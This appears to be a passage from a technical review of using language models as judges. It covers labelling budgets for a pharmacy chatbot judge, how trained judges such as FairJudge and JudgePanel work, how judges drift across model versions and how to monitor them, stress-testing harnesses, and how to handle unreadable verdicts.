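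**Worked examples and reference answers** are common in specialist judges, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In one medical study, the prompt included one case where an AI system's advice matched a specialist's and one where it didn't. Li and colleagues know of no large controlled comparison in healthcare that holds the task fixed and varies the examples or the reference material. Li, Dou and colleagues found that adding a sample answer can change many scores. Labelled answers are needed to show whether the changes are improvements.

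**Collecting a small set of local labels** has the best-supported benefit for the effort it takes. Sixteen labels were enough to improve confidence in most of Afrin and Shihab's transfers, and Asgari and colleagues needed only 36 to fix an over-strict rubric.

### A worked example with label counts

Suppose a company has a judge that passes or fails general health answers, and it wants to use the judge on a hospital pharmacy's chatbot. The subject is more specialised, and the hospital has a new rule: any answer about a child's dose must refer the user to a pharmacist, even if the dose is right. The team plans four sets of answers. The sizes come from margins of error and are not a published standard:

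| Set | Answers | Pharmacists per answer | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40 | 2 | 80 | Settle the standard |
| Development | 60 | 1 | 60 | Choose the prompt |
| Contrast | 60 | 1 | 60 | Test the new rule |
| Test | 200 | 2 for half, 1 for the rest | 300 | Measure the final error rates |

That is 500 labels, or about 25 hours of pharmacists' time at three minutes each.

1. **Settle the standard.** Two pharmacists label the pilot answers separately and discuss every disagreement. If they often disagree, they rewrite the rubric and label a fresh pilot set.
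2. **Choose the prompt.** The team tries the rubric with and without a glossary of drug names, reference answers and worked examples, and compares the verdicts with the pilot and development labels. With only 100 answers, it should prefer the simplest prompt unless another is clearly better.
3. **Test the new rule.** Half of the contrast set gives a correct child's dose without a referral, so the old standard passes these answers and the new one fails them. The other half is the same answers with a referral added, which should pass under both. Suppose the judge passes all 30 answers with a referral but also passes 12 of the 30 without one. It is still applying the old standard in 40% of the cases that matter. The team can ask it two factual questions instead, whether the answer gives a child's dose and whether it refers the user to a pharmacist, and have a program apply the rule. The team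 then repeats the test, and also rewords the questions to check that the verdicts hold.
4. **Repeat the checks that need no labels.** The team reruns the judge on the same answers and tests it for length and formatting bias, using the pharmacy chatbot's own answers.
5. **Refit the confidence.** If low-confidence answers will go to a pharmacist, the team fits temperature scaling on the 100 pilot and development labels and discards the correction from the old task.
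6. **Measure the error rates once.** The test set is a random sample that nobody has used to adjust the prompt. Suppose the pharmacists mark 150 answers correct and 50 incorrect. The judge passes 138 of the correct ones and fails 35 of the incorrect ones, for a sensitivity of 92%, give or take 4 points, and a specificity of 70%, give or take 13. The team also uses these answers to check the confidence correction and choose the cut-off.

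A judge that misses about 30% of wrong answers can't approve pharmacy advice alone, though it could help decide which answers a pharmacist reads first. Narrowing the margin on specificity from 13 points to 9 would take 100 incorrect answers in total, which means labelling about 200 more randomly sampled answers. If the team wants to compare two chatbots, it needs labelled answers from each, since a judge's errors can differ between them. If the team changes the judge's prompt after seeing the test results, the original 200 answers become development data, and the next measurement needs new ones.

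## Training a judge for consistency, low bias and adaptability together

An alternative to improving the prompt is to train a model specifically to judge, so that it follows the rubric, ignores irrelevant features and gives stable verdicts without extra calls. Trained judges usually do better than the models they started from, but there is much less evidence that one training run can produce all three properties.

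### Prompting a general model or training a specialised one

A general model needs only a prompt, so a developer can start immediately and switch when a better model comes out. But every verdict costs money, the developer may have to send the answers outside the company's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model. A specialised judge is usually smaller, runs on the developer's own computers and changes only when the developer changes it.

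The computing cost of training can be modest. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge in about 24 hours on eight high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the training run costs about $580. The same money would buy roughly 38,000 comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.5 cents each, the cost in Soumik's tests. Labels, failed training runs and staff time can easily cost more than the computing.

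Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* that developers often can't retrain closed models. A trained judge therefore usually starts from a weaker open model, and it may work only on the kind of task it was trained for. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes many earlier judges as tied to specific prompts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested the specialised judge Prometheus 2 alongside general models and concluded that most specialised models are too limited for general use.

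### How FairJudge describes judging

FairJudge, which Yang, Feng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct attempt to train for all three properties. They describe a judge as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible verdict:

π(y | x, c, m)

Here y is the verdict, x is the item, c is the context (such as the rubric or a reference answer) and m is the format, pointwise or pairwise. A different rubric may favour a different answer, so changing c can rightly change the verdict, but changing only m should not change which answer the judge prefers.

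The training data came from 100,000 records collected for an earlier judge, JudgeLM. Each record has a question, two answers and a score for each answer. Yang and colleagues sorted the records into 16 topics and drew a sample of about 7,900, balanced by topic, difficulty and winner. This raised the share of hard cases from 6.1% to 16.8%. They then added rubrics and reasoning, and varied irrelevant features such as answer order, length and formatting. The finished training set has 16,000 examples.

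### One example for each training stage

The invented examples below follow the three stages of FairJudge's training. They use the earlier case of the customer whose headphones broke too late for a refund but in time for a free repair. Answer A explains both rules. Answer B, which is longer and has headings, promises a refund.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** gives the model an input and a good output, and makes that output more likely.

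- *Input:* the question, the company's policy, both answers, and a rubric stating that the answer must describe the policy correctly and that length and formatting do not count.
- *Output to learn:* "A states both rules correctly. B promises a refund that the policy does not allow. Verdict: A wins."

In some examples, the model has to write the rubric too.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

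- *Input:* the same material, with answer B shown first.
- *Preferred output:* "A wins, because B misstates the policy."
- *Rejected output:* "B wins, because it is more detailed and better organised."

Training raises the following probability, where y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ is the rejected one and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage:

p = σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

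The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly p responds to changes in the model. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so p is 0.5. With β = 1, p rises to 0.8 if training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one.

The paper's main text says the rejected outputs show bias. Its appendix says the preferred output comes from a stronger judge and the rejected one from a weaker judge. A weaker judge also makes mistakes unrelated to bias, so this stage may improve general accuracy as much as resistance to irrelevant features.

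**Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model produce several outputs for one input, gives each a reward, and makes those with higher rewards in the group more likely. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

- *Input:* answers A and B, with reference scores of 9 and 3 that the judge does not see.
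- *Outputs and rewards:* "A wins" three times, for 2 points each, and "B wins" once, for 0.
- *Advantages:* the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each "A wins" gets +0.58 and "B wins" gets −1.73.

In the pointwise version, the judge scores each answer separately. It earns 2 points for matching the reference score, 1 for being off by one and nothing for a larger error.

Yang and colleagues present this last stage as a reward for agreement between the two formats. But according to their appendix, the reward compares each output with the reference scores, not with the judge's output in the other format. Correct verdicts in both formats will agree, so the training should still help, but it can also reward the judge for contradicting itself. Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 7, and the judge scores the answers 7 and 8 but picks the first when comparing them. It earns half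 the maximum reward for each score and the full reward for the comparison.

### What FairJudge improved

The largest FairJudge model has 8 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for text and images. The first four rows show the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels, and the last shows how often pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed:

| Test | Before training | FairJudge-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
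|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human labels) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| JudgeLM | 73.8 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| FairJudge's own benchmark | 66.4 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| RewardBench | 82.1 | 84.8 | – | 83.3 |
| Agreement between formats | 60.6 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

The 7-point gain on PandaLM is the best evidence for the method, because the labels come from people and the test set comes from another project. FairJudge's own benchmark is less independent because it came from the same pipeline as the training data. People checked it for formatting problems and leaks but did not relabel the answers. On the JudgeLM test, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B had slightly higher agreement, although FairJudge had the better F1 score.

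FairJudge improves consistency only slightly, and its judgments still conflict in about a third of cases. Its starting model already led Qwen2.5-72B by 7 points on this measure, and training widened the lead to nearly 12. That gain of about 5 points has a margin of error of about 4, because the benchmark has only about 1,000 items. The comparison includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and its two large models date from 2024.

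To see what each stage contributed, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time and measured agreement with the labels again:

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |
| Without SFT | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| No judge training | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |

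Every stage improved accuracy, and no single stage accounts for most of the gain. These tests don't show whether each stage had its intended effect. The team would have to measure bias with and without DPO to show that DPO reduces it, and repeat the consistency test without GRPO to show that GRPO makes the formats agree.

### Three properties, one partly measured

According to its abstract, FairJudge reduces some biases, but the main results and appendix contain no measurements of bias. The paper also doesn't measure how much the judge's verdicts vary across repeated runs on the same input.

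The paper also doesn't test whether FairJudge follows a changed rubric. Its gains on PandaLM and RewardBench suggest that its training also helps on other collections of answers, but a judge could do well on both while ignoring an unusual rubric. A better test would have FairJudge compare the same two answers under conflicting rubrics, such as one that rewards brevity and one that rewards detail. The appendix has one example in which FairJudge follows a rubric and another model doesn't.

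FairJudge can also skip its written reasoning, which cuts the time to judge 1,000 items on one consumer graphics card from about 17 minutes to 79 seconds. Yang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal but give no figures for it.

Training can make a judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. Feng and colleagues compared the trained judge M-Prometheus-3B with its base model on the easy half of their SAGE test. Swapping the answers changed 53.0% of the base model's preferences and 24.5% of the trained judge's. The trained judge was still less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, which changed 7.2% of its preferences on the same set.

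### JudgePanel imitates a discussion

JudgePanel, from August 2026, trains one model to write a discussion between several judges. Qian and colleagues first had a panel of larger models judge 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had human labels. Three "speakers" judged each pair separately. If they disagreed, they discussed it, and if they still disagreed, a final judge decided. The researchers kept about 8,500 transcripts with the correct verdict and trained Qwen3-14B to write similar ones.

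In one transcript, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One speaker prefers the answer with the clearer explanation. Another notices that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong, and the final judge calls a tie.

Learning from the panel discussions worked better than learning from verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and resists being swayed by style, accuracy was 76.3% after supervised training on the labels, 77.6% after training on one model's reasoning, and 83.8% after training on the discussions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that a trained judge needed access to a stronger judge's reasoning to be effective.

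Reinforcement learning then rewarded a correct verdict, useful discussion, skipping discussion when it wasn't needed, and the right format. A wrong verdict could earn partial credit if most speakers had been right before the final decision. The efficiency reward was negative if discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

Models learn the format quickly, so the system shifts weight towards rewards that are still below target. Suppose correct verdicts have a weight of 5, a target of 0.95 and a current average reward of 0.75:

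1. The gap is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.
2. The proposed weight is 5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 5.5.
3. To avoid sudden changes, the new weight mixes the old and proposed ones: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 5.35.

Adjusting the weights in this way raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 85.0% to 87.5%.

It is less clear that the discussions themselves correct errors. When a speaker changed its verdict on a RewardBench pair, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time. Qian and colleagues compare this with 50% for random changes, but JudgePanel was right on 91.3% of all RewardBench pairs. The pairs on which a speaker changed its verdict may have been harder than average, so discussion could still have helped. A fairer test would compare the majority verdict before and after discussion on the same pairs.

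### Specialised judges against general models

JudgePanel beat all 12 models in its comparison, which included both general models and specialised judges. These are some of the accuracies:

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% |
| Think-J-32B | Specialised | 63.7% | 90.5% | 79.8% |
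| Skywork-Critic-70B | Specialised | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| JudgePanel-14B | Specialised | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| JudgePanel-14B, adapted to each test | Specialised | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

The specialised judges before JudgePanel did not consistently beat general models. Three scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on RewardBench, but none matched it on JudgeBench, RM-Bench or PPE, a set of human preferences. A developer who looked only at RewardBench could therefore have chosen a judge that scored lower on the other three.

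FairJudge's comparisons show a similar pattern with older judges. PandaLM-7B matched 65.8% of the labels on PandaLM's own test set, compared with 70.1% for Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size. On RewardBench, the figures were 53.0% and 77.3%. Switching to a newer model can help more than specially training an old one.

The same may be true of JudgePanel, because Qian and colleagues didn't compare it with frontier models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 21 points higher than JudgePanel on JudgeBench and 3 points higher on RewardBench. The two studies used different numbers of JudgeBench pairs, so the JudgeBench scores aren't exactly comparable, but the 21-point gap is large enough to matter. JudgePanel makes most sense for developers who can't send their data to an outside provider or who need a very large number of verdicts.

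It also seems to be fairly resistant to position bias. On JudgeBench, it chose the same answer in both orders 82.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% for Skywork-Critic-70B. The paper says the judge was the most consistent on every benchmark, but on RewardBench that was true only after adaptation. One of the RM-Bench figures must also be wrong or cover different items, because the paper reports that the unadapted judge was right in both orders on 89.5% of pairs but right overall on only 87.5%.

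Adapting JudgePanel to a new domain takes 200 to 500 labelled pairs and about five minutes of training, plus the time the panel needs to discuss the pairs. Adaptation raised its accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the benchmark. The other judges were not adapted, so JudgePanel's unadapted results give a fairer comparison.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

Other systems reward consistency more directly than FairJudge does. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scores each of two answers and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for picking correctly and loses half a point if its scores contradict its choice. The much greater weight on accuracy discourages the judge from becoming consistently wrong.

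In the same project's GRPO training, every output picked the same winner in 78% of groups. A reward based only on that choice would have made every advantage in those groups zero, so the judge would have learned nothing from them. The team therefore also penalised scores that were far from the labels, since scores can differ between outputs that pick the same winner. The judge has not been validated against human preferences in Indian languages, although 72% of its training examples came from the project's Indic data.

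TrustJudge reduces contradictions when the judge runs, but a developer can also remove them from the training data. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which covers judges for robot videos, edits the training scores to fit the comparisons. If A won the comparison but scored 3 while B scored 4, the method replaces both scores with 3.5.

Developers who can collect only one kind of label should consider labelling whether an answer meets each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these labels can be added up to decide which of two answers is better, while a preference between two answers doesn't show which criteria either of them met.

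Long rulebooks create another kind of inconsistency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for its models. The judges were usually more lenient when given all the rules together than when given one at a time. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule on regulated advice, it judged that a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old broke that rule, but it found no violation when given all 57.

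Requiring the judges to go through every rule reduced the inconsistency for three and increased it for two. Liao and colleagues then used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B so that its verdict on the whole rulebook matched the strictest of its original verdicts on single rules. The share of new scenarios with conflicting verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole rulebook but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so the judge had not simply become more lenient about each rule.

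The trained judge may not be more accurate, because false alarms add up over 57 rules. If each rule had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the judge would find a violation in about 68% of harmless scenarios. Training would then teach it to repeat those false alarms. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because it had no correct labels for the scenarios.

Evidence also conflicts on whether separate verdicts are better. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were usually more accurate with one criterion per call. But *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 general models compare answers in seven languages on five criteria, and when the judges had to explain their verdicts, separating the criteria made every judge agree less with people. The judges also often gave reasons that supported their own verdicts when people had preferred the other answer. A developer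 should check a judge's separate verdicts against human labels before training the judge to match them.

### New formats, newer models and unfamiliar questions

A judge trained in one format may fail in another. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges to assess single images and then tested them on choosing between two. The judge trained only on example outputs depended too much on the single-image format. A judge trained with reinforcement learning adapted better, scoring 82.2% on safety but only 60.6% on how well an image matched its description.

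Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran the most controlled comparison of training methods. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution to a hard maths problem, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results on new questions:

| Starting model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO together |
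|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

Training helped every model, and combining the two methods worked best each time. The judges in the table learned from solutions by relatively new models. Singh and colleagues also trained judges on solutions by older, weaker models, and all of these judges did worse when they assessed newer models. For example, the Mistral judge trained with DPO fell from 68.6% to 65.4%.

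Most of that drop may not come from outdated training, because the untrained Mistral model's accuracy also fell, from 40.8% to 38.0%. The newer models' solutions were probably harder to judge. Comparing two trained judges on the same new solutions better measures what retraining adds. Training on solutions by newer models raised accuracy from 65.4% to 69.7%, a gain of 4.4 points before rounding. The paper's text gives the gain as 7.6 points, which doesn't match its table.

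Unfamiliar questions caused a larger drop. The retrained Mistral judge scored 79.1% on new solutions to questions from its training set, but 69.7% on solutions to questions it had never seen. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. Testing a trained judge on familiar questions, even with new answers, will therefore overestimate how well it works on unfamiliar ones.

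## Keeping a judge dependable in use

A judge that passed every check in March can give different results in June because the provider has updated the model, a colleague has edited the prompt, or users have started asking about new topics. A team that relies on its scores therefore has to keep testing the judge as well as the system it grades.

### The judge is the whole pipeline

The same answer can get a different score if the judge's model, prompt, rubric, settings or parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's response) changes.

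The parser that extracts a judge's verdicts gets the least attention. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade a very small model's answers to trivia questions. The first results showed 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones, because the parser searched for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed the error only because they had already read some of the wrong answers.

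A judge's consistency can also depend on how the model is called. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that a judge's verdicts agreed with each other less often when it ran inside an agent program than when the same model was called directly.

For every verdict, a team should therefore store the exact model version, the full prompt and rubric, the settings, the parser version and the judge's raw response. A recorded model version may still become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study, and Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini Pro model planned for a comparison.

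### What a new version can change

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays. In every pair, switching to the newer judge changed the average score, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would appear to write much worse even if both groups wrote equally well.

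An average can also hide more serious changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and each pair showed a different problem:

| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Recalibrate the scores |
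| The order of the proposals | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| The ability to tell proposals apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Mistral's failure would have been easy to miss because all 252 responses the researchers checked had a readable score, and the written comments were specific to each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model could still distinguish good code from bad, so the problem came from that combination of model, prompt and task.

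Zhang and Yang stress that switching to Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Much of that change was noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and rerunning the same version also changed the selection. Switching versions added 14 percentage points to that noise for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

One test uses about 200 calls on a small set of proposals, including some known to be sound or flawed. It checks whether more than half the scores are identical, whether the order changes more than it does between reruns, and whether more than 10% of items cross the cut-off. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly indicated that recalibration was needed, but it underestimated the problem. The two versions disagreed at the cut-off on 12.5% of the test items and 33% of the larger set. Recalibration reduced disagreement on the larger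 set to 19%.

### Is a larger or newer judge better?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two families. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference points. The first three data sets below ask the judge to pick the better of two answers, and the last asks for one of three grades:

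| Data set | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

In 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a clear gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise sets. One release could still be better than another, since 419 items are too few to detect a gain of 2 points. Two judges with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes.

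More accurate judges were less biased. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 11.7–14.7% of those from the MiniMax models. On the researchers' padding test, the rate fell from 54.7% to about 13%. Accuracy and the effect of swapping had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges, but on only one data set.

Asking the same judge to vote several times hardly helped, because it tended to repeat its errors. The correlation between errors on different votes was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to only 48.2%. A formula that accounted for the correlation predicted the accuracy of repeated voting to within 2 percentage points, while one that assumed independent errors was typically off by 8 or 9.

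Debates between two judges produced much larger measured gains, but these may be overstated. When Qwen3 1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, which may have lowered the starting accuracy. It saved neither the raw responses nor a count of these failures, so the size of the effect can't be determined. GLM-5.1 also scored slightly higher alone (90.0%) than in its best debate with a Qwen3 partner (89.7%).

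### A routine for maintenance

1. **Keep a fixed set of answers that people have labelled.** It should come from the judge's own task and include good, bad and borderline answers. Nobody should use it to improve the prompt.
2. **Rerun the judge on this set on a schedule and after every change.** Compare individual verdicts and the spread of scores as well as the average.
3. **Run the old and new judges side by side before switching.** Use both the fixed set and recent answers, and repeat the swapped-order and repeated-run checks from Norman and colleagues' protocol.
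4. **Don't put old and new scores on the same chart.** Rescore the old answers or mark the break, and refit any calibration or statistical correction.
5. **Add newly labelled answers regularly.** *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed. A fixed set can't reveal this.

The size of the set depends on the smallest change worth detecting. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores, so they usually need larger sets.

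### Did the judge change, or the chatbot?

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a support chatbot's answers in one month and 72% in the next, with 1,000 answers each time. The team also has 200 fixed answers, of which the judge originally passed 160. The chatbot can't affect these old answers, so rerunning the judge on them separates the possible causes:

| Live answers | Fixed answers | Likely explanation |
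|---|---|---|
| 80% → 72% | 80% → 80% | The chatbot or its users' questions changed |
| 80% → 72% | 80% → 73% | The judge became stricter |
| 80% → 80% | 80% → 73% | A stricter judge may be hiding a better chatbot |

In the second row, the judge fails 18 fixed answers that it used to pass and passes 4 that it used to fail, a net loss of 14 out of 200, or 7 points. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the judge has almost certainly changed. If it became stricter by the same amount on the live answers, that explains 7 of the 8 points they lost. The remaining 1-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the chatbot could still be somewhat worse.

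If the old judge is still available, the team can get a better estimate by running it on the new month's 1,000 answers. If it passes 79% of them, the estimated change in the chatbot's pass rate by the old standard is −1 point, give or take 3.5.

The human labels show whether the new judge is an improvement. If people marked 15 of the 18 newly failed answers as incorrect, the judge has become stricter mainly by catching real mistakes.

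Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this idea into a continuous monitor. The judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen fixed answer, and the monitor keeps a running total that works like a gambler's bet that the judge has changed. The total starts at 1, and each rescored answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (expected gap − observed gap)

The gap is the difference between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet. This total tests whether the judge has become stricter, and a second total with the sign reversed tests whether it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet gains nothing on average, so the total rarely grows large. With five criteria, two directions and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the alarm goes off when any total reaches 5 × 2 / 0.1 = 100.

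The limit holds however often the team checks, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In Li's simulations where nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated after every new score gave false alarms in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for the betting method.

Li tested a monitor that rescores a fixed set of answers to detect changes in the judge. In simulated streams of 1,200 chat answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge partway through. With 200 fixed answers and one rescored for every five live ones, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 more answers. With 50 fixed answers and one rescored for every 20 live ones, it detected the change in only 4 runs. When a stricter judging prompt made the chatbot appear worse, the monitor correctly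 attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The full system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

### Stress tests with RAND's harness

A fixed set contains only the answers that someone thought to include. The research organisation RAND offers free software that creates harder tests from a team's own examples. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it works:

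1. The team supplies graded answers, the rubric and the judge's prompt.
2. A language model rewrites each answer. One version clearly breaks the rubric, so the judge's verdict should flip. The other versions should keep their original score: one changes only spacing and indentation, one paraphrases the text, one is longer and one is shorter.
3. The software also makes exact copies to test whether the judge repeats itself. For graded scales, it writes new answers aimed at each score.
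4. A second model checks that answers written for a particular label or score deserve it. A person can then accept, edit or reject each one.
5. The judge grades the answers, and the software reports how often it gave the expected score on each test, with confidence intervals and costs.

For an AI agent's transcripts, one model plans a series of edits that break or satisfy the rubric, and another carries them out. These transcripts needed the most human work. Reviewers changed none of the rewritten text answers, but they edited 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the rubric, partly because the model's safety training limited what it would write.

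The trials covered student essays scored from 1 to 6, two safety benchmarks (HarmBench and FORTRESS) and transcripts of agents given harmful tasks. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected result, averaged over the tests:

| Judge | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Agent transcripts | Cost per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% | $0.001 |
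| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | $0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% | $0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% (Opus 4.5) | $0.022 |

Llama was the cheapest judge and did best or nearly best on everything. On the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations, while Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that followed the rules. Each benchmark contributed only 10 to 16 original items, and a score of 50% on ten items has a margin of error of about 30 points.

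The results of Dev and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that formatting changes harm judges more than wording changes do. The software compares each verdict with the expected score, not with the judge's verdict on the original answer, so a judge that was already wrong about the original also fails the formatting test if its verdict stays the same. On the essays, judges gave the expected score for 37.5% of the exact copies and 35.0–52.5% of the reformatted versions, so there is little sign that formatting did harm. On FORTRESS, the rate fell from 83.3% for exact copies to 57.5% for paraphrases, but only to 72.5–82.5% for reformatted answers. Only the HarmBench results fit the conclusion. Teams that use the software should therefore compare each result with the one for exact copies.

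### Invalid outputs

Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists the common cases: a word instead of a number, a number outside the scale, a range such as "7–8", and an explanation that reaches the length limit before giving the score. These made up less than 3% of outputs for every judge tested. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes another case that is harder to notice, a correctly formatted response with empty fields.

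The rate of unreadable verdicts can be much higher. It was about 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of Ayyagari's pilots, mostly because responses ran past the 4,096-token limit. Ayyagari had set the model's reasoning to the minimum, which probably contributed. Requiring a fixed response format removed nearly all the failures. The main study also had a rule to stop if more than 1% of a run's verdicts were unreadable.

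Silently dropping items that have no usable verdict can bias the result. Long or confusing answers may produce more unreadable verdicts, so the missing items are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, 100 of its verdicts are unreadable, and it passes 720 of the other 900, for a reported pass rate of 80%. If it would have failed all the missing answers, the rate would be 72%, and if it would have passed them all, 82%. A rival chatbot with a pass rate of 78% and no missing verdicts could therefore be better or worse than this one.

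When some judgments are unreadable, reporting results with all of them counted as positive and then as negative shows whether they matter. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tried both options, and also left the unreadable judgments out, on a set of 52,500 judgments of which 5.8% were unreadable. The choice changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points for five of the seven judges and by at most 6.1 points for the others. The smallest model had by far the highest share of unreadable judgments, at 23%.

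Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from unreadable output, which makes sense because the two need different remedies. A higher length limit can fix a response that was cut off, but not a judge's refusal to read harmful material. Dropping refusals from a safety test could also remove the worst responses and make the tested model look safer than it is.

### Sending uncertain items to people

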